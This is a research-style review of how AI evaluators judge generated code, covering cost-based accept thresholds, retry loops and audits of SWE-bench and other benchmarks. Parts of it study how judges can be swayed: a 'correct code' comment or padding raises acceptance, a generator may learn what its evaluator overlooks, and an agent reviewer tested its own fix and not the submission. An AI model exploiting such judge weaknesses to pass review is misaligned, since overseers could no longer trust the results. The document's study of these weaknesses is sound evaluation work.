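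This is a version of the rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), and it assumes that correct verdicts carry no loss. If a missed defect carries a loss of 9 and a needless rejection carries a loss of 1, the evaluator should accept only code that is more than 90% likely to be correct. Suppose the coupon patch is 85% likely to be correct. Accepting it has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the evaluator should reject the patch even though it is probably correct.

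With those costs, X's original setting costs 125 per 100 submissions, the midpoint setting 64 and the strict setting 45. Rejecting every submission would cost 70, which is less than the original setting. If both mistakes cost 1, the order reverses, and the three settings cost 17, 19 and 33. The same evaluator should therefore pass about 40% of the submissions in the first case and about 74% in the second. Neither figure equals the 70% that are correct, so the share of correct submissions is the wrong target for the pass rate.

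The radiologists' behavior follows from the same rule. If passing a defect is 9 times as bad as rejecting correct work, a perfect evaluator passes the 70 correct submissions. An evaluator that can't tell correct submissions from defective ones can only treat each as 70% likely to be correct, below the 90% needed to pass, so it should reject all 100. A low pass rate can therefore be the right response to an evaluator's weakness, in which case telling it to be more lenient would only let more defects through.

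The rule works directly on an evaluator's scores only if the scores are calibrated probabilities. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, makes the same point with a lending example, in which the threshold needs no tuning if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. The overrated work in Shum and colleagues' example is correct only 60% of the time. If accepting incorrect work counts as a loss of 9 and rejecting correct work as a loss of 1, accepting that work has an expected loss of 3.6, against 0.6 for rejecting it.

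### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a generator keeps trying until the evaluator accepts an attempt, and each attempt is independent. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that the final answer is then correct with probability q(1 − r)/a, which is the share of accepted submissions that are correct. This share is the evaluator's *precision*. Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as precision minus the generator's own success rate. When 70% of submissions are correct, the gain is 13 percentage points for X, 17.5 for Y and zero for Z.

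Lu and colleagues tested this on real retries, using every pairing of 12 models as generator and evaluator and allowing up to ten attempts. Verifier gain was a good predictor of how much retrying improved results, and a better one at ten attempts than at three. The tasks covered mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions, but not programming.

A high precision on average can conceal a very low one on hard tasks. Take a task on which only 10% of attempts are correct. Out of 100 attempts, X accepts 9.5 of the ten correct ones and 40.5 of the 90 defective ones. Half of the attempts pass, and only 19% of those that pass are correct. Retrying can't raise that figure, because each new attempt faces the same evaluator. Iyengar gives a formula for a fixed number of attempts, N, when the system picks at random among those the evaluator accepts:

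success = precision × [1 − (1 − a)^N]

For X on this task, the success rate is 9.5% after one attempt, 18.4% after five and never more than 19%. With a perfect evaluator, it would be 41% after five attempts and 88% after twenty.

Lowering f helps far more than additional attempts do. At the strict setting in the table above (r = 45%, f = 5%), X would accept only 10% of attempts on this task, and 55% of the accepted attempts would be correct. The loop would need ten attempts on average instead of two, and the 10% pass rate would look far too strict on a dashboard, but the finished work would be correct nearly three times as often.

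The evaluator isn't told which tasks are hard, but each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this effect with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on HumanEval. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The chance that the task is easy falls from 58% to 17% after one rejection and to 3% after two. A program accepted on the first attempt is therefore 84% likely to be correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

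Eventually another attempt does more harm than good. When Stroebl and colleagues weighted the harm of a false acceptance at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. When they weighted the harm heavily enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The models are old and the programs short, so the exact limits won't carry over to current agents, but the reason for having a limit probably still applies.

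When an agent gets only one attempt, a strict evaluator can lower the pass rate. Iyengar analyzed coding agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, with a language model judging each patch. Submitting every first attempt solved 32.5% of the tasks. Submitting only patches that the judge rated at least 50% likely to be correct solved 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there were no other attempts to submit instead. Iyengar's planning method used no judge for one attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. The pass rate counts a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad, so a team that would have to deal with wrong patches might still prefer the filter.

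A team could repeat the review instead of the attempt, but this helps only if reviews go wrong at random. Iyengar simulated this by drawing verdicts from eight models on mathematics answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models, and taking the majority of nine verdicts raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the models shared fewer mistakes, the same procedure cut that share by a quarter.

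Most coding loops also pass the evaluator's criticism back to the generator, so the attempts aren't independent. Useful criticism raises q from one round to the next, which may be why the critics that Zhang and colleagues tested did so well. But the generator may also learn from feedback what this evaluator overlooks, which would raise f. Either way, more tasks end in acceptance. Even without feedback, if X approved 80% of attempts, it would approve at least one attempt on more than 99% of tasks within three tries, so the share of tasks that eventually pass mostly reflects the retry limit.

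### Where pass rates are useful

A sudden change in the pass rate is worth investigating, since it could come from a new generator, harder tasks or an update to the evaluating model. To find out whether the evaluator has changed, a team can periodically rerun it on a fixed set of old submissions. Their quality can't change, so a shift in their pass rate must come from the evaluator or from chance. With 200 new submissions in each period and a true pass rate of 80%, the observed rate will often stray by five points through chance alone.

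A steady pass rate is less informative than a changing one, because opposing changes can cancel out. If a coding agent improves from 70% to 90% correct while the evaluator becomes stricter, the pass rate can stay at 80%.

We can also use pass rates to compare evaluators if they all judge the same submissions. An evaluator with a higher pass rate is more lenient overall, but not necessarily worse. To find out which is more accurate, a person needs to check only the submissions on which the evaluators disagree, because on the rest they are all right or all wrong. Comparing generators by their pass rates is riskier, because it gives the right order, with the gaps shrunk by the factor J, only if the evaluator does better than chance and makes errors at the same rates on each generator's work.

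Pass rates are most informative when the correctness of the submissions is already known. The equation reduces to a = 1 − r if every submission is correct (q = 1) and to a = f if every submission is defective (q = 0). An evaluator that passes 190 of 200 correct programs and 90 of 200 defective ones wrongly rejects about 5% of correct programs and wrongly accepts about 45% of defective ones, the same error rates as X.

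A team should report these two figures separately, because a single share of correct verdicts again depends on the mix. Collot and colleagues describe two models that checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, which 8.3% of the responses contained. One model caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the other managed 57% and 92%. The second gave more correct verdicts overall (90% against 85%) only because harmless responses were so common. Collot and colleagues prefer the first for its higher J (0.61 against 0.49). That preference makes sense for comparing generators, where J determines the size of the signal. For a gate, the choice should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

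## Experiments on code known to be correct or defective

In most recent experiments on programs known to be correct or defective, AI evaluators accepted few bugs but rejected too much good code, whereas builders such as Rajasekaran complain that evaluators are too lenient. Part of the disagreement arises because the experimenters mislabeled some programs as correct or defective, and part is probably due to the code and bugs they chose.

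### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen gave five models 737 short Python tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. The tasks came from HumanEval, the similar MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), and QuixBugs, a set of small algorithms with known defects. The models saw the task and one program at a time, but no tests. The shortest prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement, yes or no. A second prompt also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

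The longest prompt made GPT-4o much stricter. On HumanEval's 164 pairs of correct and buggy programs, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120, while the number of buggy ones it accepted fell from four to zero. Even if half of all submissions were buggy, as they were here, the longest prompt would be better only if a missed bug did more than 19 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Other models changed less. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false rejection rate on the same programs rose from 26% to 36%, and Mistral Small 3.1 became more lenient on them when the prompt asked for an explanation without a fix.

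Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half, the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model cited a requirement that was not in the task, as when an evaluator faulted the coupon code for not checking for malformed dates. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model that answers immediately could not have used its explanation to reach the verdict. For such a model, the request for an explanation and a fix must have made the verdicts worse.

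*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) directly tested the effect of the order of verdict and reason, using code in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. For three models that answered briefly, asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Asking for a step-by-step analysis after the verdict tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by 1 point. The two changes together raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false rejections. They had little effect on models that already reasoned at length before answering.

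Farrag repeated Jin and Chen's experiment in November 2026 with six newer models and the same programs and prompts. All six again rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt, but they rejected far fewer overall. With the original scoring, their average false rejection rate under that prompt was 20.3%, compared with 60.7% for the older models. The prompt had a similar proportional effect, multiplying false rejections by 1.37 in the new experiment and 1.45 in the old one.

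The sampling settings and system prompt had changed along with the models, so the comparison can't show how much the better models contributed to the lower rates.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Farrag also checked whether the programs labeled "correct" were correct. In the code that Jin and Chen released, each MBPP test consisted of three assertions inside a function that nothing called, so any program that loaded without an error passed. All 533 supposedly correct programs passed, and so did 252 buggy ones. When Farrag made the code run the assertions, 507 of the "correct" programs passed and none of the buggy ones did.

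The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 tasks. Each reference solution appeared about six times on average, so an evaluator that rightly rejected a faulty one could be marked wrong repeatedly. Eight faulty solutions accounted for 46 of the pairs. Of the 528 distinct programs labelled buggy, 277 did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the prompts told the models to ignore. With their indentation repaired, 28 of these programs matched a reference solution with no known defect. If a model followed the instructions and accepted them, each would have been counted as a false acceptance.

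In the first stage of the audit, Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests available and set aside those whose label the tests contradicted or could not confirm. This left 1,036 programs, including Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. Farrag later found counterexamples, valid inputs that produce a wrong answer, for 79 of the remaining programs labeled "correct". One task was to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the reference solution returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

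Some of the counterexamples came from a filter that Jin and Chen had proposed to correct false rejections. It runs the submitted program and the evaluator's proposed fix on the same inputs, and overturns the rejection if the two behave alike or if the fix fails where the original works. In Jin and Chen's experiment, the filter cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%.

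When Farrag used the filter, the fix and the supposedly correct program often gave different answers. In 64 of these cases, the task allowed the input. The task supported the fix's answer in 57 of those 64 cases and the original program's answer in two.

Farrag then examined every program labeled "correct" that at least one model had rejected under the longest prompt. This review found 39 of the 79 defects, many of them in Java translations that failed on very large integers or negative remainders. In 29 of the 39 cases, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect, but the original scoring would have counted its rejection as a mistake.

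The table shows how the rates change as the labels improve. "Audited" labels survived the stronger tests, and "adjudicated" labels also reflect the counterexamples and a check of disputed programs against the written tasks.

| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explain and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
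| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The last two rows include the Java programs and weight the results differently, so better labels don't account for all of the drop from the second row to the third. The drop from 16.0% to 5.9% is easier to interpret. Most of the newer models' apparent excess strictness disappeared once Farrag corrected the labels.

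The adjudicated rates may be slightly too low. Farrag searched hardest among rejected programs, so some accepted programs probably have undiscovered defects but still count as correct acceptances. The rates also depend on what counts as a defect. For 29 programs, the only fault appears at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer that Java can store. If those programs count as correct, the false rejection rate rises to 5.0% for a verdict alone and 8.7% for a verdict with an explanation and fix.

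Mahmud's experiment shows that incorrect labels can also make evaluators look lenient. Mahmud confirmed every label by simulating the circuit, but six of the 120 modules labeled buggy worked exactly like the reference and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models seemed to miss.

### The spread between models

After removing six pairs, Mahmud had 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules, and 97 of the buggy ones were real failures by code-writing models. Twelve models reviewed the modules one at a time without running them. Eleven of the twelve accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules rejected ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. In total, the models made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances.

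| Model | False rejection | False acceptance | Youden's index (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 0.33 |

Strictness alone cannot explain these differences. GPT-4.1 rejected 65 more correct modules than Claude Haiku 5.5 but caught only two more bugs. It was much worse at telling correct modules from defective ones, and its false acceptance rate was low because it rejected most modules.

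A model that rejects most modules will reject some buggy ones without identifying the bug. Mahmud therefore used other models to check the explanations, and a human reviewed those the models judged false. The explanation named the real defect in 94% of the correct rejections. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them. Its other objections would have given a generator little useful information for repairing the code.

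A model's rejection rate in one experiment is a poor guide to its rate in another. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of Mahmud's correct modules but 10.8% of the correct programs in Farrag's audited set, even when Farrag asked only for a verdict. Some of those rejections were justified, and the two experiments also used different prompts and languages.

A strong model that can run code can still reject many correct programs. Farrag tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, on 143 correct and 157 buggy HumanEval programs, using the longest prompt. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 26 of the correct ones, or 18.2%. The six models without tools had rejected an average of 8.8% on the same benchmark. These figures use the audited labels, so some of the 26 rejections may have been right.

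The agent's tools may have helped so little because it almost never used them to test the submitted program. According to its logs, it ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, and in 168 of these it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and then ran only the fix. It ran the submitted program as given just once. In the coupon example, this would be like changing `<=` to `<` and confirming that the new version accepts a coupon on its last day, which shows that the new version works but not that the old one failed. The experiment covered only one agent at one setting. Another agent, or the same one told to reproduce the fault first, might do better.

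Within a model family, larger models may also reject correct programs less often. Under the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for the smaller Qwen 3.8 Flash. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule, and in Mahmud's experiment Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected more correct modules than the newer but smaller Haiku 5.5.

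### Names, comments and padding

An evaluator can also change its verdict on a program whose behavior stays the same. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected correct and incorrect programming contest entries in five languages, removed the comments, and made changes that could not affect the programs' results. The models they tested are now old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

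Adding the comment "correct code" at the top raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance rate from 49% to 83% for correct Python programs and from 17% to 42% for incorrect ones. A comment that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect. GPT-4o rejected 40% of correct Java programs instead of 14%, and accepted 22% of incorrect ones instead of 37%. Replacing variable names with strings of 24 random letters usually made the models more lenient, although a person would probably find such code harder to follow.

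In these examples, acceptance of correct and incorrect programs moved in the same direction, so the comments mainly changed how strict the evaluators were. For Llama, Youden's index even rose slightly, from 0.33 to 0.41. Coding agents often comment their own code, so an agent that confidently describes what its code is supposed to do might get a more lenient review than one that writes the same code without comments.

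Comments can also help an evaluator, so removing them all before the review is not an obvious solution. In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models chose the correct program from a pair, and removing comments lowered their average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%. Swapping the order of the two programs had a larger effect, changing some models' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

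*Bias in the Loop* (2026) finds similar effects from the wording around the code. A GPT-based evaluator had to choose the correct one of two unit tests. Distracting material in the prompt lowered its accuracy from 77% to 63%, although the tests were unchanged. Because the evaluator had to pick one of the tests, this result doesn't show whether distraction would make an evaluator stricter or more lenient when deciding whether to accept or reject a single piece of code.

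### Planted bugs and natural bugs

Experimenters often make a buggy program by changing one detail of a correct one, such as reversing a comparison. A bug that a coding model produces may be harder to spot, because the model wrote the surrounding code to fit it. If so, experiments with planted bugs would underestimate how often an evaluator accepts the defects that occur in practice.

Mahmud tested this explanation on 42 circuit designs, comparing the same correct version of each with one that had a planted bug and one that had a natural bug. The twelve models together missed 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%) and 28 of 504 natural ones (5.6%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions at about the same rate in both comparisons, 21% and 22%. Planted bugs therefore make evaluators look safer than they are. But a miss rate of 5.6% is still low, and the models rejected far more correct modules than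 they accepted buggy ones, so the use of planted bugs can explain only a small part of the conflict with builders.

The difference was much larger for older models. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to judge functions written by the same models or by human programmers. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight, accepted 50% of the incorrect Java functions and 35% of the incorrect Python ones. The researchers then planted a bug in functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted, and each model caught at least 88% of the planted bugs.

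Some of those rejections of buggy functions may have had little to do with the bugs. When Crupi and colleagues rewrote the same functions without changing their behavior, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python versions.

GPT-4o shows a similar contrast between experiments. When asked only for a verdict, it accepted between 2% and 11% of the buggy programs in Jin and Chen's three benchmarks. It accepted between 37% and 43% of incorrect contest entries in four of the languages that Moon and colleagues studied. Those entries contained real mistakes by human programmers, which may help explain the higher rates, but the tasks and prompts also differed.

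In CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues tested 26 evaluators on errors that strong code-writing models had made naturally. The best evaluator chose the correct answer from a pair 82% of the time, averaged over three kinds of task. Several older models without a separate reasoning stage scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. When ten of the models scored each program separately from 1 to 5, the correct and incorrect programs typically tied in about half of the pairs. A gate has to judge one program at a time, so it would have had trouble with many of these errors however strict it was.

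### Who wrote the code

The correct programs in these benchmarks are mostly human-written reference solutions, while builders use evaluators on code written by models. Crupi and colleagues compared the two with a *bias coefficient*, a − q, where a is the share of functions that an evaluator accepts and q is the share that pass the tests. The table gives the coefficient for Java functions, with a row for each evaluator and a column for each author.

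| Evaluator | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | DeepSeek Coder 33B | CodeLlama 34B | Human programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | +0.41 | +0.35 | +0.24 | +0.21 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | +0.28 | +0.29 | +0.24 | +0.30 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 34B | +0.42 | +0.46 | +0.41 | +0.37 | −0.27 |

An evaluator with identical error rates for model-written and human-written code could produce this same pattern of signs, which makes the evaluators look generous to models and harsh to people. The researchers kept only human-written functions that passed the tests, so q is 1 and the coefficient is −r, which can never be positive, however lenient the evaluator is. Much of the model-written code was wrong, so false acceptances could raise its coefficient considerably.

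There is some evidence that GPT-4-turbo judged correct human-written code more strictly than correct model-written code. It rejected 47% of the correct human-written Java functions but only 28% of all the correct Java functions it judged, so it must have rejected less than 28% of the correct model-written ones. This difference may reflect the difficulty of the tasks, because the human-written solutions covered every task, while the models' correct solutions covered only the tasks they could solve. A fairer test would compare correct solutions to the same tasks. Separately, the coefficients for an evaluator's own code showed self-preference only in GPT-4-turbo, with a negligible effect size.

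### From single functions to whole applications

Length is another possible reason builders see more leniency. Moon and colleagues tested this in a limited way by adding unused functions to programs. Adding eight lengthened the Python programs from about 350 characters to nearly 2,000, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate rose from 37% to 53%, while its false rejection rate fell from 20% to 11%. In Mahmud's experiment, however, longer circuit designs received the most rejections. Those designs came from a different source, so length may not have been the cause. Unused functions also add nothing that an evaluator needs to understand, whereas a longer circuit usually has more interacting parts.

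The evaluator might also lack information about the rest of the project. Crupi and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the functions that needed nothing beyond the language's standard library, and their conclusions about how well the models judged did not change. They did attribute 32% of a sample of false acceptances to missing context. Missing context can cause individual mistakes, but it was not the main reason those models judged badly.

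None of these experiments tested whole applications. The longest of Mahmud's modules had 134 lines, so an evaluator could read all of it alongside a precise specification. Rajasekaran's evaluator had to choose which parts of a game maker to try, and it could miss a broken tool by never using it. This kind of false acceptance is much less likely when an evaluator reads a short function. This difference may plausibly explain much of the conflict, but the explanation has not yet been tested.

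The two settings also treat small faults differently. In the experiments, a program that fails on one valid input is defective, so the evaluator has no reason to consider how serious the fault is. Rajasekaran's early evaluators did weigh the seriousness of the faults they found, and talked themselves into approving the work. Jin and Chen found loosely similar behavior. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself in 147 answers, and in 88% of those it accepted the program and then described a fault in it. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it usually rejected the program and then explained why it was correct. None of these experiments varied the seriousness of faults to test whether evaluators excuse smaller ones.

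Builders may notice leniency more easily than strictness. If an evaluator approves a game in which the characters don't move, anyone who plays it will see the mistake. But when an evaluator rejects a working feature, the generator changes it, and the builder sees only the finished version and a slightly larger bill. Builders could check for wrongful rejections by keeping a random sample of rejected work and testing whether the reported faults were real.

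## When tests and maintainers disagree about what is correct

The newer models in Farrag's experiment looked far less strict once Farrag had corrected the answer key. With short functions, one valid input that produces a wrong answer is usually enough to show that the program is defective. Changes to real projects are harder to label. They are usually checked against the project's tests or the judgments of its *maintainers*, the developers who decide what joins the project. These two standards often disagree, so an evaluator can only be called lenient or strict relative to one of them.

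### One judge, two references

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, examined 115 patches that a coding agent had written for 48 bugs at Google. Every patch passed the test that had exposed its bug. Three of the researchers compared each patch with a list of requirements for fixing that bug and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 44 patches valid and 71 invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same patches against the same requirements and accepted 63.

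| | Reference: tests | Reference: human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches, according to the reference | 115 | 44 |
| Correct patches that the judge rejected | 52 | 3 |
| False rejection rate (r) | 45% | 7% |
| Defective patches, according to the reference | 0 | 71 |
| Defective patches that the judge accepted | none to judge | 22 |
| False acceptance rate (f) | unknown | 31% |

The judge rejects almost half of good patches by the tests' standard, but accepts almost a third of bad ones by the reviewers'. A team might therefore make it more lenient if it trusts the tests, or stricter if it trusts the reviewers.

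The reviewers were experienced engineers, but they had not written the code, and their verdicts were not fully reliable. Before any discussion, all three agreed on only 81 of the 115 patches. They disagreed on the other 34, often over whether a fix could include unnecessary changes, and those 34 included 14 of the judge's 22 false acceptances.

### Tests that pass wrong patches

Much of the evidence about faulty tests comes from SWE-bench, which takes real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch from the description and the existing code, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote for the original fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks left after software engineers screened out flawed ones.

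One task was to make the curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, handle missing values in the x and y data. The developers' test used data with missing values in both. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the results had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it fails when only x or only y has a missing value.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) exposed this patch by having GPT-4o write extra tests and running them on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix. When the two behaved differently, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were inadequate. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong.

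The benchmark's program for reading test logs had also missed some failures. Altogether, Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that had counted as passing, 169 of them in SWE-bench Verified and the rest in a smaller subset, SWE-bench Lite. Correcting the results changed 11 of the 45 rankings on the Verified leaderboard, but the top score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the developers changed for the original fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all of each project's tests on patches by three agents, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed. It also used generated tests to compare patches with the developers' fixes, and found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. Many differences were harmless or debatable, but in a sample of 77 such patches, 28.6% were certainly wrong.

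Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. If so, an evaluator that perfectly judged whether patches work would appear to have a false rejection rate of about 11% when scored against the tests.

The gap between passing tests and being correct was wider in earlier work on automated program repair. Shi and colleagues cite three tools tested on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Only 51.5% to 62.5% of the tools' test-passing patches were correct.

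### Tests that fail valid patches

Tests can also be too specific. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make a diagram-drawing tool in the pylint project show the types declared in a program's code. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error.

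OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the task description left out. One task described a single bug in a function of SymPy, a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. OpenAI calls tests like pylint's "narrow", but Yu and colleagues use that word for tests that cover too little.

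The audit covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing. The 59.4% is a share of those tasks and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

Overly specific tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning mentioned the version of the Django web framework that introduced it. When tests like these are the reference, a patch written without such knowledge may count as defective even if it is as good as the remembered one that passes.

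OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the labels for individual tasks from either audit, so other researchers can't simply exclude the broken ones.

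Lenient tests may be more common than these figures suggest, because a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks done with help from Claude, describes many tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register on a forum without an email address, but the tests supplied one. In another task, the tests wrongly required an "is not one of" check to return false for a value that was not on the list.

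When tests wrongly reject a valid patch, an evaluator that accepts it will appear lenient. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* examines 152 patches that failed the benchmark's tests but got a higher score from the company's AI judge than the average passing patch. About 23% were valid solutions with a different design, and the judge was wrong about roughly a fifth. Nearly half fixed the main problem but failed on something incidental. These percentages are only a rough guide, because a language model sorted the cases and Faros AI sells evaluations of this kind.

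A judge's instructions, like a test, can be too specific. Shi and colleagues had a language model draft the judge's lists of requirements from the original fixes. With the unedited drafts, the judge rejected 15 of the 44 valid patches. After engineers edited the lists, partly to remove details that merely described the original fix, it rejected only three.

### What maintainers reject

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Five models had written the patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

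METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, its benchmark for a good patch. The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the models' test pass rates. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the adjusted gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That percentage comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 54% and 80%, which would put the gap between roughly 15 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the pytest gap may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

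Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, such as style that did not follow the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem, so part of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions comes from functional faults that the tests missed.

Before adjustment, maintainers accepted a third to a half as many patches as passed the tests. An evaluator that matched the maintainers' decisions exactly would therefore reject half to two-thirds of the patches that pass the tests, and it would look far too strict if it were scored against them.

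Maintainers rarely found that the tests had rejected valid work. They reviewed 31 failing patches across 27 tasks and found this problem on only one task. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and OpenAI had picked tasks that its model kept failing.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy maintainers. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current agents may do much better.

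### Requirements outside the tests

Some of the maintainers' requirements can be tested too. In Pydantic, a library for checking data, a contributor added a way to leave certain extra fields out of the output. The feature worked, but a reviewer objected that it changed a public interface and would break existing programs. The contributor added a new parameter instead, as the reviewer suggested.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned review comments like this one into 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. For each task, a language model found a place in a project where the reviewer's requirement would make sense and planted a bug there. One set of tests checks whether a patch fixes the bug, and another checks whether it meets the requirement.

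Four models attempted every task with the requirement provided. Of the 644 patches that fixed the bug, 221 (34%) broke the requirement. Even GPT-5.5, the most successful of the four, broke it in 67 of its 227 working patches. About half of the working patches broke the requirement when He and colleagues withheld it.

These shares don't measure how often ordinary patches would fail review, because He and colleagues kept only tasks where a natural fix could pass the functional tests and still break the requirement, and because no maintainer judged the results.

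Withholding the requirement also recreates a flaw that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests check behavior that the task never mentions. Such tests are an unfair measure of an agent's ability, because the agent may have had no way to know about the requirement. But a maintainer would still have good reason not to merge a patch that doesn't meet it.

### Choosing a reference

Tests are the best reference for whether code does what the task requires, provided someone has checked them against the task. A team can strengthen them with extra cases and run the project's whole test suite. It should also read a sample of the disagreements between the evaluator and the tests, since either could be wrong.

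Maintainers' judgement is the natural reference for whether a patch is ready to merge. METR's 68% shows that a single past decision is an unreliable label, but a shared list of requirements should make the labels more consistent. In a trial by Shi and colleagues, three reviewers who each wrote their own requirements agreed only weakly on 52 patches, with a kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Three new reviewers who shared carefully written requirements reached 0.66 on the same patches.

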